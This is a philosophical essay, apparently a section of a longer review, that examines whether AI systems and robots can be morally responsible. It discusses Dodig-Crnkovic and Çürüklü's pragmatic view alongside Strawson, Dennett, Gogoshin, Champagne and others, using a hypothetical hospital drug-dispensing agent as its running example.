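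One objection in the classical tradition is that praising or blaming a machine is pointless because praise and blame mean nothing to it. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü reply that engineers could program praise and blame to have meaning for an agent in the same way that goals and obstacles do. Engineers might later also give machines synthetic emotions, since emotions seem to regulate behaviour very effectively.

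This reply shows that blame could have meaning for a machine in the sense of influencing it, but the objection was that a machine could not understand blame. Checkmate has meaning for a chess program in the sense that it steers the program's search for a move. Engineers could likewise let a nurse's complaint steer the dispensing agent, so that it gives doses like the one she complained about less often. But a nurse who blames someone also thinks that he did wrong and expects him to see it. The agent could adjust its doses after her complaint without understanding any of that, as it might adjust them after a change in the price of the sedative.

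The next objection is that machines lack mental states such as intentions. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü answer that it is unclear what such a state involves. They also point out that people ascribe intentions to one another based on behaviour, because nobody has access to the inner workings of another person's mind. Engineers have much better access to those of a computer.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof that machines have inner states but assumes that colleagues have them. However, it concerns the evidence for intentions and leaves open what intentions are. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that measles is a rash. Behdadi and Munthe discuss Linda Johansson's proposal to separate these questions by treating any entity that shows the usual outward signs of beliefs and desires *as if* it had them, while still holding that a moral agent needs such states.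 This would give engineers most of what they want in practice, but it accepts the classical definition of moral agency.

The remark about access to computers can also count against a machine. Suppose the dispensing agent apologises after every alarm, and its engineers find a table that pairs alarms with apologies. The engineers then have better grounds for denying that the agent feels regret than anyone is likely to have for denying that a colleague does.

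Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü then argue that both objections rest on the same mistake of treating the machine as an isolated entity. In practice it belongs to a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations and machines carry out an activity together and responsibilities are spread across a network. Ascribing a degree of responsibility to a machine within such a network has "essentially a regulatory role". They also note that a corporation can have a collective responsibility that differs from that of any individual in it.

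This reply mostly sidesteps the objections. If people ascribe responsibility in order to regulate behaviour, it may not matter whether the machine has intentions. But a machine can be part of a responsible system without being responsible itself, just as the hospital's doors and screens are.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) raise a related difficulty for responsibility in degrees. Some philosophers have suggested that robots could be partly responsible for what people do under their influence, even if robots are not full moral agents. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either, because only a moral agent can have a share of responsibility.

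Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü could answer that responsibility is more like skill, which a beginner already has a little of. They too set a condition for responsibility, but it is only that the agent can perform a task and assess its outcome. So their disagreement with Hakli and Mäkelä is over how demanding the condition should be.

Finally, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü predict that learning machines will become so advanced that people will readily ascribe intentions to them, though these intentions will be artificial and come in degrees. Machines would then meet both classical conditions. This prediction fits oddly with the reply about isolation, because if responsibility is a means of regulation, there is no need to wait for intentions. Perhaps it is a fallback for readers who still hold the classical view. Those readers will ask whether artificial intentions are really intentions, which was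 already in dispute.

### Artificial morality

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's positive view starts from an analogy between artificial intelligence and artificial morality. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial agent's ability to accomplish tasks that people have traditionally thought to require human intelligence, and artificial morality as its ability to behave in ways that people have traditionally thought to require human morality. They accept that artificial intelligence is a different phenomenon from human intelligence, even where it produces the same behaviour, and presumably they would accept the same about morality.

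The analogy works well where only results matter. A sum is correct however someone arrived at it, and much of the dispensing agent's moral duty is similar, since the patient needs 5 milligrams whatever the reason for giving it. The analogy works less well for Kant's shopkeeper, because he can charge the right price without being honest.

The definition is also broad enough to include a vending machine with fair prices. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü can say that such a machine has artificial morality to a very low degree, but at that level the term describes little more than harmless behaviour.

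Duncan Purves and two co-authors go further and argue that a machine could never make moral decisions for the right reasons, even if its decisions were indistinguishable from human ones or better, because it would lack consciousness and practical wisdom. Behdadi and Munthe reply that, without independent support, this assumes what it sets out to prove. If beliefs and desires are dispositions, as some philosophers think, then nothing obvious prevents a machine from having them. Behdadi and Munthe admit that the point about consciousness is harder to dismiss. Either way, the analogy with artificial intelligence cannot settle the matter without an argument about what moral reasons are.

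For most of their purposes, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü can leave open whether artificial agents' morality is genuine. They quote Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, who observe that these agents have moral consequences either way. A falling tree can also hurt people, but an artificial agent may be able to monitor and regulate the harm it causes. A dispensing agent does this if it checks a patient's breathing and stops its own pump.

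Wallach and Allen call this middle ground "functional morality". It lies between operational morality, where the designers have settled the moral questions in advance, for instance by fixing a maximum dose, and full moral agency, which may be beyond any technology. A functionally moral machine can assess some of the morally important features of its situation and respond to them. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü also cite Peter Asaro, who proposed a continuum from amoral agents to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might gradually move.

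Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü claim that how much ethical competence a machine needs depends on what it does and how intelligent and autonomous it is. A search program raises relatively simple concerns. A program that trades stocks or sells cars needs the norms of that business, so that it does not cheat its customers to enrich someone else. They compare this to a hierarchy, in which leaders have greater and more complex responsibilities than people at the bottom, although everyone's contribution counts.

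### From responsibility for a task to moral responsibility

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü trace the pragmatic approach to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and P. F. Strawson. On this approach, moral responsibility is a social mechanism for encouraging good actions and discouraging bad ones. The main purpose of this mechanism is to ensure that a system behaves well in future, and assigning blame is secondary. They use the term "functional responsibility", or "artifactual responsibility", for the limited responsibility that a machine can have through its role in such a system.

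In a footnote, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü make the idea more precise by citing Michael Davis, who distinguishes nine senses of "responsibility". They pick out one of these, responsibility as a domain of tasks, or things one is supposed to do, as a type they want to ascribe to robots. This is the same as task responsibility, which is hardly controversial for the dispensing agent.

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü need a further step to reach moral responsibility, one that Dodig-Crnkovic had already taken with Persson in 2008. In *Sharing Moral Responsibility with Robots*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson argued that there is reason to call a system responsible for a task if it handles tasks intelligently, learns from experience and makes autonomous decisions. They added that, since technology matters morally to people, responsibility for a task with moral consequences "could be seen as moral responsibility".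 In the 2012 version, responsibility for a morally relevant task should come with functional moral responsibility.

The step is doubtful because "moral" first describes the importance of the task and then a kind of responsibility. Lives depend on a smoke alarm doing its task, but nobody thinks it has done wrong when its battery fails. Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson exclude the smoke alarm by requiring intelligence, learning and autonomy. But a guide dog meets those requirements. It learns and refuses commands that would lead its owner into traffic, and its owner's life may depend on it. If it fails, people will retrain or retire it, but few will think it morally responsible for the accident.

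The step from an assigned task to a moral duty looks more natural when the agent is human. If a manager gives the pharmacist the task of stopping dangerous doses, she acquires a moral duty to watch the screen because she was already a moral agent with duties not to let patients come to harm. The assignment specifies what those duties require of her on this shift. It would not follow that assigning a task to something without any duties creates a duty.

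Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü might reply that "functional moral responsibility" is their own term and that they may define it as they like. The step is then safe, but it no longer connects with the sentence about essential characteristics. If ethical behaviour requires ordinary responsibility, functional responsibility does not supply it. If functional responsibility is enough, the sentence means that an agent behaves ethically only if it has a morally important job, can do it and can assess the outcome. It is hard to see why that would be essential, since someone who stops to help a stranger behaves ethically without having such a job.

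### High Reliability Organizations

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü take as their practical model the High Reliability Organization, which does complex and dangerous work safely. They mention examples from aviation, health care and the nuclear industry, and add that the Fukushima disaster is a reminder of how risky the nuclear industry is.

In such an organisation, engineers first try to remove foreseeable hazards from the design, and add several layers of barriers to contain malfunctions. The second defence is a safety culture, in which managers and staff assume that errors will happen, report them openly and use them to improve procedures. After the overdose, investigators would first look for what failed. They might find that a single wrong figure could reach a pump without a second check, and that the pharmacist's screen refreshed too slowly to be useful.

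Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü use this model to answer the objection that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. They point out that punishment and blame are no longer the main part of safety even for people. Work in modern technological systems involves so many people and such complex processes that it is generally impossible to blame one person. In their view, reprogramming an agent is the solution if it makes the system safe.

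But under the description of safety culture that they quote, from patient-safety teaching material at Duke University, an organisation should deal with errors in a non-punitive manner "unless behaviour is truly egregious". A tired nurse who mislabels a syringe and reports it can expect help and perhaps a better labelling system, but a nurse who switches off an alarm so that he can sleep can expect to lose his job, even if neither error hurt anyone. The two cases differ largely in what each nurse knew and how much each cared. So to apply its own policy, the hospital has to ask about mental states, which the pragmatic approach was meant to avoid.

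Organisations also have a reason for holding back blame that does not apply to machines. People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and an organisation cannot learn from mistakes it never hears about. Managers therefore choose not to punish staff whom they could in principle blame. The dispensing agent has no such fear, and its log is available whether or not anyone punishes it. A policy of rarely blaming people does not show that an agent can be responsible if nobody could ever properly blame it.

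Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü consider egregious behaviour by a machine and propose a corrective mechanism equivalent to regret or remorse, or anything else that would stop the machine from repeating its mistake. That could protect the next patient, but it doesn't explain what would make a machine's behaviour egregious rather than just very harmful.

The comparison does support a more modest conclusion, that a hospital can assign tasks to people and machines, find out why something went wrong and fix the arrangement without deciding who deserves blame. This holds even if the machines are responsible only in the sense of having a task.

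### The responsibility of engineers

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü insist that artifactual responsibility can "by no means reduce the responsibility of engineers", though they acknowledge a widespread concern that people will hand their own responsibility over to the machine. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which in their version makes manufacturers responsible for preventing harm and for showing that their technology is not harmful. They also hold that engineers must try to anticipate the ethical consequences of any development they can reasonably foresee.

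Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü also endorse a set of rules that an international committee led by the computer scientist Keith Miller was drafting. The first rule makes people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with one another and with people who knowingly use the artifact as part of a sociotechnical system.

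We can consistently hold a machine responsible without holding its engineers any less responsible. Sharing responsibility need not reduce anyone's part in it, and two people who rob a bank together can each be fully responsible. But the worry is mostly about how people will behave, and the committee's rule cannot stop a company from blaming the machine when a patient wants an answer. Asaro, whose continuum of agency Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü adopt, warns against treating robots as moral agents prematurely.

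If the engineers' responsibility stays exactly as it was, one may also ask what the machine's share adds. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü answer that it helps people understand and regulate the whole network. Recording what each component should do and check is useful, but an ordinary technical specification can do that without calling anything responsible.

### Later versions of the view

Dodig-Crnkovic and her co-authors developed the view over many years. Dodig-Crnkovic and Persson had already described responsibility as a social regulatory mechanism and moral agency as a matter of degree. They said producers should ensure that a system works properly in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, and called for additional safety measures because nobody can test a system in every situation. *Towards Industrial Robots with Human-like Moral Responsibilities* (Çürüklü, Dodig-Crnkovic and Akan, 2010)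 followed with two pages on factory robots.

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) restated the view in a November preprint, *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. The *Journal of Bioethical Inquiry* published it in nearly the same words in May 2025 (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2025). They again treat responsibility as a role within a sociotechnical system, and hold that a machine "inherits responsibility for outcomes" when people delegate tasks to it. The machine is responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically, while people remain responsible for designing, overseeing and updating it. They assign "ultimate responsibility" to the people who create, deploy and regulate such systems.

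The later paper gives more weight to speed. Machines now act faster than people can supervise them, so Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues suggest using some AI systems to monitor others. They illustrate ethical design with a two-stage proposal by Gianfranco Basti and Giuseppe Vitiello:

1. Engineers build ethical constraints into the training process. A trading system, for example, learns to maximise profit subject to conditions on where its capital comes from and where it goes.
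2. Before the system acts, a separate program checks its decision against explicit rules, using a formal logic of obligation and permission. People can inspect this program's reasoning even if they cannot follow that of the trained system.

In the hospital, a checker of this kind could compare each dose with the doctor's prescription and block the 50 milligrams. It would also leave a clear record of the rule it applied. Basti and Vitiello think that a system with both features counts as ethically accountable, even though its learned part remains opaque. But the record would show only why the checker approved or blocked a dose, not why the learned part chose 50 milligrams. A checker with a badly written rule would also approve a dangerous dose and leave an equally clear record.

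Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues are less clear than the 2012 paper about whether they mean the machine's responsibility to be moral. They open with a passage by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who writes that AI applications are obviously not responsible and that the sociotechnical system must bear the responsibility. They say their view does not contradict hers, but that is hard to reconcile with delegating responsibility to the applications, unless they mean only responsibility for tasks.

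An unsigned summary from Mälardalen University, *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, interprets them that way. According to the summary, AI responsibility in their sense "does not imply moral or legal responsibility" and is "task-level". If that is what they mean, they have given up the inference from task responsibility to moral responsibility, and a defender of the classical approach has little to object to.

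In 2012, Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü's first reply to the classical approach was that engineers could make praise and blame meaningful to a machine. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues now abandon guilt and punishment as means of regulation because these "have no relevance for machines". Defenders of the classical approach have said much the same all along, and used it to argue that machines cannot be responsible.

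## Is responsibility as social regulation still moral responsibility?

Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü trace their pragmatic approach, which treats responsibility as a means of encouraging good conduct, to P. F. Strawson and Daniel Dennett. Neither philosopher held quite this view, and Strawson's paper contains a well-known criticism of a very similar one.

### Strawson's reactive attitudes

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson tried to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens. Those he calls optimists think people could still be responsible if determinism were true, because blame and punishment would still help regulate behaviour. The pessimists reply that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for blaming someone. They think a person has to deserve blame, and that nobody could deserve it if determinism were true.

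Strawson starts from how much people care what others feel towards them. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will not resent it in the same way. Resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that a person sees in an act, and gratitude is a response to goodwill. Both are reactive attitudes, as are indignation, which is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt, which a person feels about her own conduct. All of them rest on a demand that people show one another reasonable regard.

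An excuse removes the resentment but leaves this demand in place. When someone is exempt, such as a small child or a deluded adult, people tend to suspend the demand itself. They take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. One can fight or negotiate with such a person, but not quarrel or reason with him. Strawson contrasts this with the participant attitude, which is the attitude of someone involved in an ordinary human relationship.

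People can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults for a while, as a hospital manager does when she estimates how many alarms a tired nurse will ignore. Strawson thinks nobody could maintain it towards everyone, whatever theory they believed.

Strawson objects that the optimists describe blame and punishment entirely in terms of policy, treatment and control, which is the language of the objective attitude. They leave out the resentment, indignation and guilt that these practices express. He writes, "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them." A woman who blames her brother for lying to her may hope that he will stop, but she is also telling him that he wronged her.

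So Strawson supports the pragmatic approach only in part. He finds the basis of responsibility in social life and rejects basing it on a metaphysical kind of freedom. He even says that the optimist's view is right once it is radically modified. But the modification he wants is to put the reactive attitudes back, and Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü do not do this. They treat blame as secondary to getting a system to behave well, much as the unmodified optimist would.

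### Is reprogramming a robot the objective attitude?

After the overdose, engineers would trace the error, change the dispensing agent's code and test it. They would not need to resent the agent or expect remorse from it. This closely fits Strawson's description of the objective attitude, except that he is describing an attitude to human beings. Taking that attitude means suspending a demand that would normally apply, and the engineers never made that demand of the agent.

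Reprogramming a machine does not by itself show that it isn't responsible. The hospital can redesign the pharmacist's screen and still think she should have been watching it. Strawson allows that the two attitudes can occur together, although he thinks they are profoundly opposed. Jonathan Bennett, whose account of the paper Strawson endorsed, tried to work out how far and why they exclude each other, but admits that he failed. Responsibility seems to depend on whether the participant attitude is available at all. The pharmacist can argue about what she did, accept that she was careless, or be hurt by an unfair accusation. The dispensing agent can do none of this, so the hospital can respond only with engineering.

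Strawson also discusses cases in between. Parents have to manage a young child, but they increasingly treat her as someone who can feel resentment and deserve it. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient, aiming to make that suspension unnecessary. Reprogramming would resemble these cases if the engineers were trying to produce a machine that people could reprimand instead of editing. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü ask only that reprogramming make the system safe.

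### Dennett's condition on responsible agents

In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), Dennett asks whether people could still be responsible if science explained all their movements mechanically. A player can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, from its program, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett calls this last method taking the Intentional stance.

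In Dennett's view, taking the intentional stance towards a machine has no moral significance. A player who dismantles her chess computer does nothing monstrous, and a hunter who tries to think like a tiger is not treating the tiger as a person. Treating something as a person requires a further choice to adopt what he calls the personal stance. He criticises Strawson for conflating the two stances. If Dennett is right, people can talk to a robot and reason about its goals without admitting it to the moral community.

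Dennett says that the further choice depends on people's ends and desires and that nobody can prove it right or wrong, which sounds like the pragmatic approach. But he also requires that influences reach the agent as information and not by what he calls a short-circuit. If someone creeps up behind a man and yells "flinch, please!" in his ear, the man will flinch, but he has not complied with a request.

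In a harder case, a neurosurgeon implants in Tom the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett considers three ways this might turn out:

- Someone asks for the brother's name. Tom finds that he has no memories of a brother and drops the belief. If he had done something rash because of it, he would be responsible, since a rational person checks the beliefs behind an important decision.
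- The surgeon has implanted so many consistent false memories that a reasonable person could not detect the fraud. Tom is then excused.
- Tom insists that he is an only child and that he has a brother. The surgery has wrecked his rationality, so he is not responsible.

Dennett reasons in the same way about hardened criminals in whom a surgeon has implanted the belief that honesty is the best policy. If they can still weigh evidence for and against that belief, they are responsible or can become so. If they are rigidly obsessed with honesty, it may be safe to let them out, but Dennett regards them as less than responsible agents. This makes it awkward to cite him in support of the 2012 view, because a machine that engineers have made safe may be just like the criminals who are obsessed with honesty.

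In later work, Dennett requires more of a responsible agent. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) holds that an agent can be morally responsible only if it can have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He saw little of this in the chess computer Deep Blue. In an essay on what makes something a person, he discusses the idea that treating something as a person partly makes it one. He also discusses the idea that it must be able to reciprocate in some way, and a group's norms cannot give it that ability.

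### The trainable dog

Schlick and Smart, who held that the point of blame is to change conduct, are better ancestors for the pragmatic approach.

Strawson's optimists have a neat explanation of excuses. They say that compulsion, insanity and some kinds of ignorance excuse people because blame does not generally regulate behaviour in these cases. A rebuke may get a pharmacist to put down her magazine and watch the screen, but it would achieve nothing if she made her mistake because the screen showed the wrong figure.

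Suppose a dog steals sausages from the kitchen. Scolding makes it less likely to steal again, and it would have left the sausages alone if its owner had been standing there. Smart's test for responsibility is whether the agent would have refrained if given a motive to, so by that test the dog is responsible for the theft. Most people would say that the dog is only trainable, plausibly because it has no idea it did wrong. According to *Luck Swallows Everything*, some philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism distinguish people from dogs by people's capacity to act for reasons they explicitly take to be moral. Schlick and Smart cannot easily add this condition, because fear of a scolding is an adequate motive on their theory.

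They could accept that the dog is slightly responsible. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü might agree, since they think responsibility comes in degrees. But then a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections would also be slightly responsible for the emails it hides, and blaming something would be no different from adjusting it.

The theory also seems to let off some of the worst people. In a note to his introduction, Watson describes watching a documentary about an American Nazi. He loathed the man but did not see him as someone he could have a moral conversation with. Watson recognises that responsibility seems to require being open to moral criticism, yet evil character and conduct seem to deserve blame more than anything else. If the point of blame is to change conduct, it is hard to explain why a man whom blame could not change should deserve so much of it.

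### Blame that develops sensitivity to reasons

Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer keep the forward-looking aim but make it more specific. In their view, blame is justified because it helps people become and remain sensitive to moral reasons. Vargas justifies the system of praise and blame as a whole, so its rules can still protect a blameless pharmacist from blame.

McGeer describes blame as a scaffold, because treating a wrongdoer as someone who can see what was wrong with his act helps him to see it. Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that McGeer and others regard this effect as more than a useful by-product, since they think being responsive to such practices is part of being a responsible agent.

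This helps distinguish people from the dog. Scolding can teach the dog to keep away from the table, but not that the sausages belonged to someone. A grandmother's anger at a teenager who took money from her purse can make him notice that she trusted him. If it does, he may also stop borrowing his brother's bicycle without asking, although nobody has scolded him for that. Watson's Nazi is still a problem. Vargas and McGeer could say that he can respond to moral reasons but refuses to, but they would then need evidence of this capacity that doesn't depend on his using it.

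McGeer (2014) places Strawson on this side, calling the position she finds in his paper "avowedly consequentialist". Strawson's remark that the optimist's view is right once it is radically modified supports her reading. But he also says that the general framework of reactive attitudes neither needs nor permits an external justification, and Vargas's argument looks like one. Strawson does allow people to criticise and revise particular practices within the framework. He could therefore accept McGeer's account of what resentment does without accepting it as the reason people should feel resentment at all.

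A machine could qualify under this theory, but it would need to do more than learn from complaints. Suppose a nurse tells the dispensing agent that it was wrong to sedate a frail patient just before lunch, because the patient choked on her food. If the agent now gives smaller doses before lunch, it may have learned only what the dog learned. It should understand the complaint as a reason, which means as information about what happened to the patient and why that matters. It should then take more care with other drugs that make swallowing difficult, including on wards where nobody complains. It should also be able to disagree, for example by pointing out that the patient choked before the sedative could have taken effect.

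If engineers could build sensitivity to moral considerations into an agent before delivery, blame would not be needed to develop it. The agent might then be responsible because of what it can do, but Vargas's justification would give people little reason to blame it. His theory depends on the fact that children have to acquire this sensitivity from other people over many years.

### Does actual practice ask for less?

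Gogoshin thinks that Vargas and McGeer expect too much of blame. A man promises to help a friend move house, but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment may lead him to apologise and to keep his promises in future. But it was wrong to break the promise whether or not the friend minded, so the resentment is not the moral reason that the man ignored. The resentment is unpleasant for him, and he can learn to avoid it without caring any more about promises. Gogoshin concludes that people are "programming one another" to behave well.

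Gogoshin also argues that people rarely consider the motives behind behaviour. They tend to ask for someone's reasons only when something has gone wrong, and the answers are often rationalisations. Someone who helps a neighbour to impress onlookers usually gets the same praise as someone who cares about the neighbour. Gogoshin concludes that, in practice, a community requires of its members only the capacity to follow its moral norms reliably. On this view, a robot with that capacity would be morally responsible. It would also belong to the moral community, if Strawson is right that the community consists of responsible agents.

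This claim concerns a fairly low threshold. Gogoshin reserves the term "moral autonomy" for agents who act from moral reasons, and does not expect robots to achieve it. Gogoshin leaves to others the question of whether engineers can program moral norms reliably enough to meet even the low threshold.

The observations about praise are fair, but people can care about motives they cannot observe. When the woman with the bruised hand learns that the man was trying to help her, her resentment fades. Gogoshin replies that motives mainly affect how people later decide on punishment, not their first response. But dropping resentment after hearing an explanation is as much a part of the practice as feeling it. Gogoshin could also treat an excuse as evidence of future reliability, since someone who trod on a hand by accident is probably not dangerous. Yet people resent a single contemptuous act even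 when the person will never have a chance to repeat it.

The threshold also has odd results for human beings. Gogoshin accepts that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, and so are not morally responsible even though others treat them as responsible. A man who has cheated pensioners every week for thirty years would then be less responsible than one who did it once. A well-trained guide dog also comes close to meeting the threshold, because it reliably does what its role requires.

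Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt or be hurt by condemnation, and that this would leave victims unsatisfied. But victims already face this problem with some people, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would make amends on behalf of wrongdoers who cannot do so themselves, and suggests using them for robots as well. This could work well for the patient who received the overdose, but the institution, rather than the robot, would be answering to her.

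### Holding responsible and being responsible

Gogoshin's argument assumes that a community's practices show who is responsible. Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) contrasts the view that responsibility is an objective property of an agent, as in Zimmerman's ledger view, with the view that it is a process in which holding someone responsible comes first.

Tigard wants to avoid both extremes, but he gives more weight to practices and uses them to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. He draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility, which depend respectively on an agent's character, its evaluative judgments and its regard for others. On this account, a machine with only one of these features could still be responsible in that respect. Tigard acknowledges that this falls short of the robust responsibility people ascribe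 to one another.

Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021), objects that holding an agent responsible cannot make it responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials wrongly accuse of spying. When they ask him where a secret briefcase is, he truthfully says he does not know. State television reports that he refuses to cooperate, and over a billion people blame him. Their blame cannot make him a spy or give him knowledge of where the briefcase is. Champagne thinks that robots similarly lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, whatever people feel about them.

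The example refutes the crude view that anyone a community blames is to blame. It is a weaker objection to a view like Strawson's, because the officials and the viewers are mistaken by the standards of their own practice, under which people are not to blame for things they did not do. The tourist is also the kind of agent the practice applies to, and it is disputed whether robots are.

Champagne's other main example is a real case from Quebec, where a woman worked in a hospital for 20 years without being a qualified nurse. He argues that people would care that she was not a real nurse even without any evidence that she was incompetent. But someone is a real nurse partly because an institution has admitted her to the profession. If being responsible were like being a nurse, a community might be able to make a machine responsible, which is closer to Tigard's view than to Champagne's. However,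 a professional body requires knowledge and skill because patients depend on them, and licensing something without either would protect nobody. Likewise, a community might have some say over who counts as responsible, but its decision would make sense only for agents with the right abilities.

Tigard (2021) replies to Champagne in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* that the two views are ends of a continuum and that few theorists hold either in its pure form. He also agrees that AI systems are too different in kind from people to be candidates for the same sorts of responsibility. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether some weaker relation between people and machines should be called responsibility.

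Champagne expects people to resist applying the term "moral responsibility" to machines. He says people want real wood in their living rooms and real nurses in their hospitals. He also notes that *Star Trek* needed an episode to establish whether the android Data deserves praise or blame, whereas viewers took for granted that the alien Worf does. These examples show that people care about the difference, but not that they are right to. Champagne allows that the assumptions behind their attitude might be flawed.

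His argument about robots that explain themselves is better. Roboticists have found that the components of a system that produce the most trusted explanations are not necessarily those that contribute most to doing the task well. So if the dispensing agent prints a reason for each dose, that reason may have little to do with how it chose the dose. In that case, a nurse who accepted the printout as the agent's answer would be accepting something that did not explain its conduct.

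### What the pragmatic approach can keep

None of these objections counts against assigning tasks to machines and correcting them. But Strawson's objection does count against calling this moral responsibility if it involves only management. The version that Vargas and McGeer defend has a better claim to be called moral responsibility, since it preserves the difference between answering a complaint and being adjusted because of one. It also fits the idea that responsibility comes in degrees, as it does for a growing child.

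That version will not do everything Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü wanted. They hoped that treating responsibility as a means of regulation would remove the need to settle what goes on inside a machine. But if regulation is meant to develop sensitivity to moral reasons, it matters a great deal whether a machine can have such sensitivity. Proponents of the classical approach ask much the same question, although Vargas and McGeer may be able to accept an answer that does not involve consciousness.

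## What capacities does responsibility require, and do AI systems have them?

Philosophers have proposed different lists of the abilities an agent needs to be morally responsible, some much stricter than others. In 2006, John Sullins proposed a fairly lenient one. He argued that a robot is a moral agent if it acts with significant autonomy from its programmers and operators, its behaviour makes sense only when people ascribe to it an intention to do good or harm, and it behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. A care robot could show this understanding by doing a nurse's job as though it grasped what a nurse owes patients.

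Mihaela Constantinescu and her co-authors (2022) derived a stricter list of conditions from Aristotle. Roughly, the agent must have caused the act, acted without compulsion, known what it was doing, and deliberated about it. They applied these conditions to artificial moral advisors, programs that would help people make moral decisions, and concluded that such programs cannot be responsible agents.

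Suppose the hospital replaces its dispensing agent with one built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The new agent reads the patient's notes, discusses doses with the nurses in ordinary English, and sometimes refuses a prescription. An observer on the ward might well say that it passes all three of Sullins's tests. The observer would find it harder to check whether it meets Constantinescu's conditions, because knowing and deliberating may involve more than behaving as if one does.

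### Intention

People do not blame a man who hits someone during an epileptic seizure, because he did not mean to do anything. The same thought supports Deborah Johnson's requirement that an agent's own beliefs and desires cause what it does. In a 2006 paper, Johnson accepted that computer systems have intentionality, meaning that they are directed at something. The dispensing agent, for instance, is directed at delivering doses, but its designers built in that directedness and its users activate it. Johnson denied that a computer can form an intention to act, because she thought such an intention must come from the agent's own freedom.

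*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models. Keshet contrasts a person who looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog in it with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because the number has meaning only for the people who read it. Keshet calls the person's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

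Keshet argues that responsibility requires the intrinsic kind because a responsible agent must be able to commit itself. Someone who promises to visit a friend understands the commitment and can later admit that she broke it. A language model may write that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking them in another conversation. Keshet thinks the model treats neither statement as binding.

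In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines beliefs and desires by what they do. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state of affairs to bring about. On these definitions, whether a language model has either is largely an empirical question. List cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a model trained only to predict text could still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with many predictions. For example, it would help a model continue an explanation of how to get from Prague to Toronto.

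Keshet replies to views of this kind that talk of a machine's beliefs may help people predict it, but does not make the beliefs real. This is a better reply to Dennett than to List, who thinks that if people need to describe a system as an agent to explain it, that is evidence that it really is one. Keshet also doesn't explain how anyone could find out whether a state is meaningful to the system itself, so his condition is very hard to apply to a machine that behaves more like the person than like the thermometer.

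*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds no strong support for attributing intentionality to current language models. It warns that although researchers can often read facts about the world off a model's internal states, this does not show that the model uses those facts to produce its text.

An intention also has to last long enough for the agent to carry it out. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that a model's beliefs and intentions persist from step to step within a conversation. She thinks a fully developed digital agent would also need a memory that preserves them from one conversation to the next. Suppose the dispensing agent tells a nurse at nine o'clock that it will check on a patient at noon. If it starts a new conversation at noon with no record of the old one, it will no longer have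 that intention.

### Control and free will

An agent is not to blame for what it could not control, and many philosophers call the relevant kind of control free will. Keshet denies that language models have it. To produce a text, a model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program then picks one, usually at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. After "Give the patient", the model might assign a probability of 90 per cent to "5" and 6 per cent to "10".

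An AI system can give different answers to the same prompt. Keshet argues that this variation is only chance, not a choice between alternatives, and that chance does not make an act the agent's own. He takes the same view of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model may produce several lines of argument and keep the most common conclusion, but in his view it does not recognise any of these arguments as a reason.

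List argues that an AI system could have free will if it met three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, whose beliefs and goals guide what it does. It must have more than one course of action open to it. And its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. List illustrates the last condition with the example of raising his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. He would have kept his arm down without that intention, and he would still have raised it if he had the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

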